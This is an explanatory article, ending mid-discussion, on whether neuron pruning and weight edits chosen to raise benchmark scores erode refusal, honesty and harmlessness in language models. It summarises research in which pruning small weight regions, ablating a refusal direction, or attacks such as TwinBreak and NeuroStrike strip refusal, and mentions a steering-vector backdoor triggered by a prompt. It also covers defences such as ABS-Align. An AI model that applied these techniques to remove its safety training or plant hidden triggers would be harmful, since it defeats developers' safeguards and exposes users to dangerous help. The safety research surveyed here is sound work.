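# Do neuron edits that raise benchmark scores weaken a language model's safety training?

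## Neurons, weight edits and safety training

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Even small models have hundreds of millions of them. Developers usually change a finished model by training it further. In a weight edit, someone instead changes chosen weights directly, often far fewer than 1% of the total, without another full training run. Some weight edits raise a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but they may also change behaviour that the benchmark doesn't test, including behaviour that developers trained into the model for safety.

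Suppose a team deletes a few hundred neurons from a chat model and its score on a mathematics benchmark goes up. Before the deletion, the model refused to explain how to make a nerve agent. The team can't tell from the mathematics score whether the model still refuses, and they haven't run a test that would show this.

A weight edit from November 2026 is a close example. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that MIT researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. The article's results table covers two mathematics benchmarks, a test of instruction following and the share of answers that hit the length limit, but it doesn't include any measure of refusal, honesty or harmlessness.

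### What a neuron does

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps a running vector for each token of the text. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer adds two corrections to it. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block, also known as the MLP, transforms the token's own vector. In most current models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the feed-forward block computes

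$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,a(x), \qquad a(x) = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x).$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector after rescaling, the three $W$s are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\phi$ is usually smooth, close to zero for strongly negative inputs, and almost equal to its input for large positive ones.

A neuron is one entry of $a(x)$, together with the weights that feed it (one row each of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$) and the vector it writes out (one column of $W_{\text{down}}$). If $d_i$ is the output column of neuron $i$, the formula becomes a sum over neurons:

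$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced an influential reading of this sum, in which the incoming weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text and the output vector acts as a value that favours the tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum, in the older, ungated form of the layer.

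Even small models have many neurons. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) worked on a mathematical Qwen model with 28 layers of 8,960 neurons each, or 250,880 in all. The formula doesn't tie a neuron to a subject. If a neuron responds both to algebra and to requests for dangerous chemistry, it adds the same vector in both cases, so deleting it to improve algebra also removes its contribution when the model processes those requests.

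### Pruning, ablation, weight edits and steering

Koltcov and colleagues write every weight edit as $W' = W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is zero everywhere except at the chosen weights. In pruning, $\Delta$ cancels the chosen weights. To prune neuron $i$, they set its two incoming rows and its output column to zero, a total of 4,608 weights in their model. This permanently removes the term $a_i(x)\,d_i$ from the sum for every input. Researchers also prune single weights, attention heads and whole layers.

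Ablation switches a component off, often only while the model runs, leaving the stored weights unchanged. Ablating a single neuron removes the same term as pruning it, so the ablated and pruned models behave identically while the ablation lasts. Researchers ablate components to find out what they do, and sometimes to change the model's behaviour. A targeted weight edit changes weights without deleting the component, for instance by adding a small vector to a few output columns.

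Steering adds a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a chosen strength $m$, to the model's activations at some layer while the model generates text, without changing the weights. A common way to find $v$ is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as truthful and deceptive ones, and take the difference between the activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with training and prompting as ways to adapt a model. Its criteria include reversibility and specificity. Steering does well on reversibility because the operator can stop adding the vector. Specificity means improving the targeted behaviour with little spillover into unrelated behaviour, so a mathematics edit that also caused a loss of refusal would not be specific.

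Steering and weight editing are closely related. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear part of the network that turns an input $h$ into $Wh + b$. Adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing the constant $b$, which shifts the output by the same amount for every input. Changing the matrix $W$ by $\Delta W$ shifts the output by $\Delta W h$, which varies with the input.

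For a single neuron this difference is easy to see. Suppose an editor takes a steering vector $v$ and writes a multiple of it, $c\,v$, into the neuron's output column, so that $d_i$ becomes $d_i + c\,v$. The layer now computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}'(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) + c\,a_i(x)\,v.$$

The extra term steers the model along $v$ with strength $c\,a_i(x)$, so it has almost no effect when the neuron is nearly inactive. In a gated layer the activation can also be negative, which reverses the steering. If an editor adds multiples of $v$ to several columns, the steering strength is a weighted sum of those neurons' activations, and the editor can choose the weights so that the sum is large only in a particular situation.

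Sun, Yan and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Steer2Edit* (2026). They compute a steering vector for a behaviour such as safety or truthfulness, then write it into the output weights of individual neurons and attention heads. Components whose average output points strongly along the vector get larger edits. Those that point against it get edits of the opposite sign, and weakly aligned components get none.

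Weight edits and steering correspond only partly. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes of both kinds in the gated layer above. A change to the incoming weights has nearly the same form as a shift in the layer's input, but a change to $W_{\text{down}}$ adds a term that steering before the layer cannot produce. Steering at the end of a block acts on the layer's contribution and the rest of the residual stream together, whereas a weight edit can change the contribution alone. Evidence that a steering vector weakens refusal is therefore a reason to test a similar weight edit, but the edit may not have the same effect.

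Some side effects are also hard to notice, because an edit that acts only when certain neurons fire can change the answers to a narrow class of requests without affecting ordinary conversation. Koltcov and colleagues point to an earlier method, SteerEdit, that exploits this by hiding a steering vector in the weights as a backdoor, which acts only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt.

### What safety training adds

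Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, including many harmful instructions and false statements. Developers then train the model for refusal, honesty and harmlessness. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the common methods as supervised instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI and preference-based optimization. In supervised tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Ostermann and colleagues describe it, developers first train a reward model on human preferences and then adjust the language model to score higher on it. In constitutional AI, part of the feedback comes from a model that applies written principles. Some newer preference methods don't use a separate reward model.

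If raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, or an admission of ignorance to an invented answer, these methods make the model more likely to respond that way. They adjust the model's weights, which a later edit also changes. There is evidence that refusal in particular depends on a fairly small part of the network.

Safety-trained behaviour includes several distinct properties. Refusal means declining a harmful request. Harmlessness is broader because it also covers harmful content that nobody asked for. Honesty means saying what the model represents as true, while truthfulness means saying what is true. A model that repeats a common misconception it has absorbed is honest but not truthful. An edit that damages a model's knowledge could therefore make it less truthful without making it less honest, and a refusal test would not detect a change in either property.

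Even refusal takes more than one number to measure. A simple test counts stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". If an edited model drops the phrase and rambles instead, the count falls as if safety had weakened, although the user received no harmful help. Harmful compliance, meaning substantive help with a harmful request, matters more. A model can reach zero harmful compliance by declining everything, so a tester also has to count false refusals (also called over-refusal), where the model turns down a harmless request. An edit that makes a model more likely to refuse may lower harmful compliance but raise false refusals.

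### How an edit gets chosen

Most searches for a useful edit follow the same pattern. The researcher scores the neurons by some estimate of their influence, tries a number of candidate edits, and keeps the one that performs best on a set of examples. Those examples are the selection set. In symbols, the search returns

$$\Delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\Delta}\; S(\Delta;\, D_{\text{sel}}),$$

where $S$ is the target score and $D_{\text{sel}}$ the selection set.

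In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) estimate how strongly each neuron drives the model's most confident answer. They then prune the top-scoring neurons in one layer at a time, in steps of 5%, and choose the layer and share that give the best accuracy. They use the same ten examples to score the neurons and to choose the layer and share.

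A held-out set consists of examples that played no part in finding or choosing the edit. Researchers need one because the best-scoring of many candidate edits owes part of its score to luck. Koltcov and colleagues withheld two such sets from the AI agent that designed their edits. A held-out set of mathematics problems can show that a gain in mathematics is real, but it doesn't test whether the edit affected refusal.

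The researcher can build safety into the search, either as part of $S$ or as a condition that every candidate must meet, or can test the winning edit for safety afterwards. Koltcov and colleagues set a condition of this kind in one of their tasks, asking the agent to raise a text-similarity score on one type of differential equation without lowering it on two others. A researcher could cap harmful compliance in the same way.

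However, a condition protects only the behavior being measured. In another task, the same group pruned a model that labels emotions, requiring the most probable label to stay about as accurate as before. All three pruned models met this condition on the selection set, but on a held-out set two of them wrote a valid label in only 2% and 7% of their generated answers, compared with 39% for the original model. Similarly, an edited model could meet a safety condition that covered only the probability of a refusal phrase, yet refuse less often in its generated answers.

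### Measured losses and unmeasured ones

For any one edit and any one behaviour, there are three possible outcomes.

Some studies tested safety behaviour before and after an edit and found a decline. The clearest cases are edits meant to weaken safety. *Localizing Safety Alignment* describes 2024 work in which researchers found a single direction in the activations that strongly mediates refusal. Ablating it suppressed refusal, and adding it made models decline benign requests. This shows that a small intervention can be enough to weaken refusal, but not that an edit chosen to raise a mathematics score would affect the same direction.

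**Safety measured and unchanged or better.** Edits aimed at safety are the most likely to belong here. Sun and colleagues report that, at matched performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest steering method they compared it with by 17.2% in safety. If such an edit also made a model refuse more harmless requests, that loss would belong under the previous heading, so each behaviour has to be classified separately. A small test can also miss a decline in safety. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 harmful prompts, its true rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

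**Safety not measured.** *FN-Prune* (2026) presents a method for removing whole "experts" (interchangeable feed-forward blocks, of which the model uses only a few per token). Its impact statement reads, "We do not assess safety, fairness, or real-world reliability". More often, readers have to infer that safety wasn't measured from a results table with no safety column, as in Franzen's report of the Qwen edit. That edit's sixfold gain in mathematics is not evidence of whether it weakened refusal, strengthened it or left it intact.

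## Where safety-trained behaviour sits in the weights

The location of the weights that safety depends on gives some idea of an edit's risk, even if nobody has tested the edited model for safety. An edit aimed at accuracy may never touch those weights if they are separate from the ones used for mathematics or reading comprehension, but if the same neurons serve both purposes, it will probably change some of them. Since 2024 researchers have found evidence of both arrangements, partly because some studied single weights and others whole neurons, and partly because refusing a harmful request seems to depend on different weights from writing a harmful answer.

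### A region that accuracy tests barely register

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for safety and for little else. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. They call single weights "neurons", so their percentages refer to weights, not hidden units. They measured general ability, which they call utility, as a model's average accuracy on six standard reasoning and comprehension tasks. They measured safety by sending the model 100 harmful requests and counting the replies that contained no standard refusal phrase.

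In the smaller model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the share of replies without a refusal from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy, originally 0.58, stayed above 0.5. Wei and colleagues got a similar result when they divided the weights another way. Any matrix is a sum of simpler matrices of rank one, and they count 4,096 such components, or ranks, in this model's matrices. Removing fewer than 100 of them (about 2.5%) badly weakened refusal. In one case, the share of replies without a refusal reached 0.71 while accuracy was still 0.58.

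A team editing a model for accuracy would get no warning of such a loss, because removing this region leaves the score almost unchanged.

Wei and colleagues also found weights that contribute to both safety and general ability. When they removed the weights most important for safety, without sparing these shared ones, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the single most safety-relevant rank lowered it to 0.38. A search for edits that raise accuracy would reject both changes. It therefore partly protects weights that safety shares with the target task, but does not protect weights used only for safety.

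The damage from an edit depends on which weights it changes, as well as how many. When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of the weights at random, accuracy dropped below 0.5 and safety declined noticeably. When they instead removed the weights that mattered least for safety, accuracy held up and the model became slightly harder to attack. So a fairly large edit can leave safety intact, or even improve it a little. However, they chose those weights using safety data, which a team working only from mathematics problems wouldn't have.

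Neuron edits change only the feed-forward layers, which is an advantage because the weights most important for safety and those most important for utility overlapped less there than in the attention layers.

Avoiding the known safety weights doesn't guarantee that an edit will preserve safety, which can fail even when those weights stay unchanged. Wei and colleagues froze them and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, which is known to weaken refusal as a side effect. After 100 training examples, 89% of replies to harmful requests lacked a refusal when two-thirds of the model's weights were frozen, compared with 94% when none were. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning created new pathways around the original mechanism. A neuron edit usually changes far fewer weights than fine-tuning does, so it is less likely to create such pathways.

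### Neurons that serve both safety and helpfulness

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied whole neurons. They took Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B and gave each model ordinary instruction tuning, then safety training on preference data. At each step of a reply, they copied the activations of selected neurons from the safety-trained version of a model into the version from before safety training.

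Copying about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the safety gain, as scored by a separate model trained to rate harmfulness. Those neurons made up 5.7% of the total in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect. Recovery was lower on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, at between 71% and 82% of the gain when calculated from the published scores.

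Chen and colleagues then compared these neurons with the ones that mattered most for other abilities. The neurons for reasoning were distinct, but those for helpfulness overlapped significantly with those for safety. The two behaviours depended on different activations of the shared neurons. Setting these neurons to the values that helpfulness training produced made safety worse, and setting them to the values from safety training made helpfulness worse. They suggest that this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that often comes with safety training.

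An edit meant to make a model more willing to follow instructions could push the shared neurons in the direction that weakens safety. An edit for mathematical reasoning seems less likely to do so. A team can't easily screen for these neurons by their output, because the tokens that the top safety neurons make more likely have no obvious connection with safety.

Copying activations into a model shows that the safety neurons can restore most of the safety gain, but it doesn't show how much safety would be lost by deleting them. The safety training in this study also could only turn existing neurons up or down, so every safety neuron was one that the model already used for something else. Full training might produce less overlap.

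Other work suggests that such reuse is common, though. Li and Kim's superficial safety alignment hypothesis (2024) is that safety training mainly teaches a capable model to choose between complying and refusing, and they describe units that training repurposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of base models with those of versions that had gained backdoors and other unwanted behaviours through fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had reused functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining. If safety training works the same way, a neuron that looks useless for mathematics may have gained a second role that a mathematics test can't detect.

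### Refusing harm and producing it

A model that stops refusing may still be unable to give a useful harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated refusal from the ability to produce harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They tested the models under several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past refusals. They scored the replies with a classifier that gives a high score only to specific, relevant help, rather than by counting refusal phrases.

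Removing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters (about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced its harmful answers, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. Removing random weights or the next-ranked weights did not have the same effect. Removing weights the researchers identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. These weights barely overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions.

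Accidentally damaging these weights would make a model less able to help with harmful requests, and could also make it less useful. The edited models refused more often, including when users asked harmless questions about financial advice, and their instruction following declined more than any other general ability. Orgad and colleagues conclude that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal.

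Refusal depends on different weights from harmful generation. Impairing either one left the other intact. Refusal was located in a few consecutive layers, while harmful generation was spread more widely. An edit confined to one layer could therefore affect a large part of the refusal mechanism or none of it.

Some abilities have no compact region in the weights. Orgad and colleagues couldn't use the same method to remove factual knowledge without damaging other abilities. Truthfulness relies on factual knowledge, so it too may have no compact region that an edit could avoid.

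Where safety-trained behaviour sits in the weights also depends on how the model was trained. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, from pretraining through to reinforcement learning. Harmful generation became separable from other abilities, beyond the effect of refusal alone, only once developers began training the model to prefer better responses over worse ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, showed no such separation when the researchers disabled refusal. Larger models showed more separation. A map of the safety weights in one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the two have the same architecture.

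### Does a neuron have one job?

The risk of accidental damage also depends on how many functions a typical neuron has. For years many researchers believed that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by storing unrelated concepts in the same neurons, which is called superposition. If most neurons were shared this way, accidental damage would be common.

Several studies from 2026 challenge that view. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audits counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new percentages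 depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single function or one that clearly dominates, although some do serve several. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model processed text, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that most neurons contribute little at any given moment. It doesn't show that refusal survived, because the error is an average over text in which refusals are likely to be rare.

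*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore have cleaner neurons and still rely on more of them for any one reply.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is only partly reassuring, because editing a neuron that contributes a single concept can still affect unrelated topics. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and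 in text about John the Gospel writer. Deleting it would affect questions about both hacking and the Bible.

Safety-trained behaviour is likely to draw on many neurons of this kind. To refuse a request for a poison recipe, a model has to recognise the substance, infer the user's intent, and begin an appropriate reply. Some of the same neurons could also help it answer a chemistry question. A chemistry edit could therefore weaken refusal even if every neuron had only one function, such as recognising a substance.

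Neurons also share a channel, the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs there rather than in the neurons themselves. If that is right, removing a clean neuron still changes a vector in which many other features share space, so neurons in later layers would receive a slightly different input, although the effect on any one of them might be small.

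The number of neurons behind a behaviour varies widely. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A small edit in the wrong place could seriously weaken refusal if refusal resembles the grammar task, but might make little difference if it resembles factual recall.

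### The chance of hitting safety by accident

Suppose a model has 32 layers with 10,000 neurons each, and a team deletes 40% of the neurons in one layer. That removes only 1.25% of the model's neurons (4,000 of 320,000), but if the choice of neurons is unrelated to safety, the team should expect to delete 40% of that layer's safety neurons. The ten-example pruning method of Ali and colleagues works on one layer at a time and can produce edits like this.

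Suppose 16,000 neurons, or 5% of the total, matter for safety. If they are spread evenly, each layer has 500, and the edit removes about 200 of them. That is 1.25% of the 16,000, the same as the share of all neurons deleted.

If the 16,000 safety neurons instead sit in four neighbouring layers, with 4,000 in each, an edit in one of those layers removes about 1,600 of them, or 10% of the total. An edit in any other layer removes none. A team that picked its layer at random would miss the safety neurons seven times out of eight. The average loss is still 200 neurons, but it comes from occasional large losses rather than a small, predictable loss with every edit.

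An edit is much less likely to miss a safety region that lies within the edited layer. If the layer contains only one safety neuron, the edit has a 60% chance of sparing it. The chance of sparing all of them falls to about 8% with five safety neurons and 0.6% with ten. A much smaller edit, such as deleting 20 random neurons from the whole model, would miss every safety neuron about 36% of the time if 5% of the model's neurons mattered for safety.

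The tiny percentages in weight-level studies can make a neuron edit look less likely to affect safety-critical weights than it is. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, each with 12,288 weights. If 40,000 critical weights, or 0.0005% of the model's weights, were scattered through the feed-forward layers with no more than one per neuron, almost 9% of the neurons would contain one. Deleting any of those neurons would also remove its critical weight. The true share of neurons is probably lower, because some critical weights lie in attention layers and several may share a neuron, but it can still be far larger than 0.0005%.

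An accuracy edit that removes safety neurons doesn't necessarily make the model noticeably less safe. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, safety improved gradually as they copied more neurons, which suggests that losing a few might do only mild damage. Deliberate attacks that target the most important neurons can do much more. The damage from an accuracy edit probably falls between these cases, depending on which safety neurons it removes and how many.

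The calculation also assumes that the choice of neurons is unrelated to safety. But a search keeps the edits that improve a particular score, which could make safety neurons more or less likely to be deleted. The search will tend to avoid deleting safety neurons that also help with the target task. If safety neurons were half as likely as others to be deleted, the expected loss in the edited layer would be about 20% instead of 40%.

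The opposite could happen if safety training had made the model too cautious on the benchmark. Some neurons might make it hedge or decline when it could have answered correctly. Deleting those neurons would raise the score, so the search would tend to select them, and the model might also refuse harmful requests less often. If safety neurons were one and a half times as likely to be deleted, the expected loss would rise to about 60%. None of the studies of safety weights described above tested edits chosen for accuracy, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

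### Spreading safety over more neurons

Developers may be able to limit the damage when an edit changes safety neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) proposes ABS-Align, a method that trains a model to refuse harmful requests without relying on its original safety neurons. During a short period of extra training, the method switches off more and more of those neurons so that other parts of the model have to take over. It switches the original neurons back on at the end. The training set is small, with 1,000 safety examples, 850 general instructions and 150 harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

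The table below shows results for four models under two attacks that prune safety neurons and one that ablates the direction linked to refusal. Each cell gives the result before and after ABS-Align. Attack scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over 313 harmful prompts, with higher scores for more useful harmful answers. For TwinBreak, which prunes in five rounds, the score uses the most harmful answer to each prompt. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused when it was not under attack.

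| Model | TwinBreak pruning | NeuroStrike pruning | Refusal-direction ablation | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% |

The method was designed around TwinBreak, so the improvement against the other two attacks is stronger evidence that safety had become less concentrated. But the improvement was far from complete, as NeuroStrike still scored 0.44 on Qwen-3-4B and 0.37 on Llama-3.2-3B. The models also became more resistant to jailbreaks that change only the prompt. Across ten types, the average share of harmful requests the models fulfilled fell from 48% to 18% for Llama-3-8B and from 69% to 27% for Qwen-3-4B.

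The false-refusal results are encouraging but less certain. Each model was tested on 100 prompts, so a single prompt changes the result by one percentage point. The training data also included 150 harmless prompts that sound alarming, taken from the same benchmark. The effect on general ability was mixed. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, Gemma-2-2B lost about two points and Llama-3-8B gained about two.

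Spreading safety across more neurons would make an edit intended to improve accuracy more likely to change at least one neuron involved in refusal, but each such change should do less damage. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's results support the prediction of less damage for attacks aimed at safety neurons. The same protection may extend to edits chosen for accuracy, but their experiments didn't include any.

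## Pruning influential neurons with ten examples

Ali and colleagues made the kind of edits those experiments lacked, deleting up to 40% of the neurons in one layer of a chat model. They used ten questions to choose the layer, the neurons and the share of neurons to delete. Test accuracy rose on every task in their main results. They didn't test refusal, honesty or harmlessness, so the safety effects of these edits are unmeasured.

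### From copying to shortcuts

The method grew out of earlier work on copying errors, in which a model learning a task from a few examples in its prompt sometimes repeats one of the example answers instead of working out a new one. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, looked for the neurons behind these errors using an artificial task, counting the vowels in a word. They deleted 1% to 10% of the neurons in one layer, choosing the layer and share on a separate set of vowel-counting examples, and then reused the same edit on other tasks. With one example in the prompt, the edit raised the small model OPT-350M's accuracy at capitalizing letters from 0.24 to 0.51. When the same share of neurons was deleted at random, accuracy was 0.23.

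The 2025 method makes a new edit for each task and has no separate set of examples for choosing it. It also has a broader target, which is neurons that Ali and colleagues suspect push a model towards confident answers through shortcuts, such as linking a keyword with a particular answer choice. If they are right, deleting the most influential neurons in the right layer should force the model to rely on something better than these shortcuts.

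Most pruning instead removes the neurons that matter least, with good reason. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, found that removing the roughly 10% of neurons most specific to a task made mathematics and coding models collapse completely. Ali and colleagues accept that influential neurons are essential in some layers, so their method searches for layers where deleting them helps.

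### Scoring a neuron by its weights

The scores come from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to measure how much each input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. The slope of the output at the actual input is a simpler measure, but it can miss a large contribution. One of their examples is $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 but stops rising at $x = 1$, so the slope at $x = 2$ is zero. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope along the whole path by the distance travelled, which here gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$, the full change in the output.

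Ali and colleagues vary a neuron's weights instead of an input. Let $M(q)$ be the model's largest logit on question $q$, that is, the raw score of the token it considers most likely to come next. They take the weights $w_j$ that feed neuron $j$ through $W_{\text{gate}}$, scale them from zero up to their trained values, and add up the effect on $M$. They then average over the $N = 10$ questions:

$$s_j(q) = \int_0^1 w_j \cdot \nabla_{w_j} M(q;\, \alpha w_j)\, d\alpha, \qquad \text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_j(q_i).$$

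If only neuron $j$ changes along the path, the integral equals the difference between its endpoints, $M(q; w_j) - M(q; 0)$. Setting the weights $w_j$ to zero switches the neuron off, because $\phi(0) = 0$ in the models Ali and colleagues used. The score is then the average drop in the model's top logit when that neuron alone is ablated. In practice the score is probably an approximation, because they scored all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B in less than five seconds per question, which is too fast to vary each neuron separately.

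A neuron with a high score makes the model more confident in its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. This step doesn't need the correct answers, although the search that follows does.

Rankings of single neurons can be very noisy. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, deleted neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared the rankings from two halves of the data. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, agreement was 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. In 90% of the groups, the effect of deleting all 100 neurons together was opposite in direction to the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

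Mishra measured the loss on reasoning text, not the top logit, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Ali and colleagues also delete hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, so errors about individual neurons matter less. But if effects on refusal cancel in the same way, a team would have to test the edited model, because it couldn't predict the edit's effect on safety by adding up safety scores for the deleted neurons.

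### Choosing the layer and the share

The search deletes neurons from one layer at a time, testing eight shares of the layer from 5% to 40%. Across 32 layers, that makes 256 settings, all scored on the same ten questions. The paper's pseudocode goes up to 50%, which would make 320 settings. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so an edit deletes about 700 to 5,700 of them, or 0.16% to 1.25% of the model's total.

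The table shows test accuracy in per cent before and after pruning. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In SST2 and SST5, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, with two and five possible labels respectively. In NLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in Balanced COPA, it chooses which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect.

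| Model | BoolQ | MMLU | SST2 | SST5 | NLI | Balanced COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 70.52 → 78.12 | 44.90 → 49.68 | 88.63 → 93.54 | – | 63.11 → 63.78 | 70.80 → 74.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.19 → 82.35 | 63.54 → 66.78 | 88.87 → 92.14 | 48.83 → 50.70 | 59.34 → 61.03 | 88.80 → 95.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 86.14 → 87.65 | 60.66 → 62.69 | 87.95 → 92.43 | 45.74 → 48.23 | 66.68 → 69.64 | 93.20 → 95.40 |
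| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.04 → 84.43 | 70.17 → 74.59 | 87.61 → 90.36 | 42.53 → 52.85 | 65.66 → 70.45 | 96.80 → 97.40 |

Random pruning produced no comparable gains. In the three newer models it changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points on any task, and in Llama-2 it lowered Balanced COPA from 70.80% to 66.00%. Ali and colleagues don't report a stricter control that searches 256 random edits and keeps the one that scores best on the ten questions. Such a control would separate the value of the ranking from the value of the search.

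On Llama-2, pruning scored higher on MMLU than the best of several steering methods that used more examples (49.68% against 48.23%), but slightly lower on NLI (63.78% against 64.21%). Ordinary fine-tuning on the full training data remained well ahead on BoolQ, at 88.75%.

Each of the 23 results in the table comes from a different edited model, so a safety test of the Llama model edited for BoolQ wouldn't cover the one edited for MMLU. Whether a neuron is useful also appears to depend on the task. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used five examples per task to find neurons that helped or hindered four language tasks, and some neurons that helped with one task hindered another. In Llama-2-7B, adjusting 100 neurons could raise accuracy by 16.7% of its original value on average, or lower it by 51.4%. Refusal wasn't among the tasks,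 but a neuron that hinders BoolQ could similarly help with refusal.

### How luck enters the choice

Suppose that all 256 settings have a true accuracy of 80%, so that none is better than any other. The chance that a given setting answers all ten questions correctly is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107.$$

The expected number of perfect scores is then $256 \times 0.107 \approx 27$. The search would report one of these settings as 100% accurate, although its true accuracy was 80%.

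This is the winner's curse. The best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, because luck helped make it the highest. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the bias is worst when many candidates are close competitors, as they are here.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the best-scoring versions. The final selection score exceeded accuracy on held-out data by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In one setting with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. These loops reused the same questions over many rounds, so a single search like that of Ali and colleagues may not inflate scores by the same amount.

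The 256 settings are also far from independent. They all start from the same model and are tested on the same questions, and within a layer, the top 10% of neurons includes the top 5%. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of perfect scores, which is still 27, but it makes them more likely to occur together. If every setting always produced the same answers, all 256 would score ten out of ten about 11% of the time, and none would the rest of the time.

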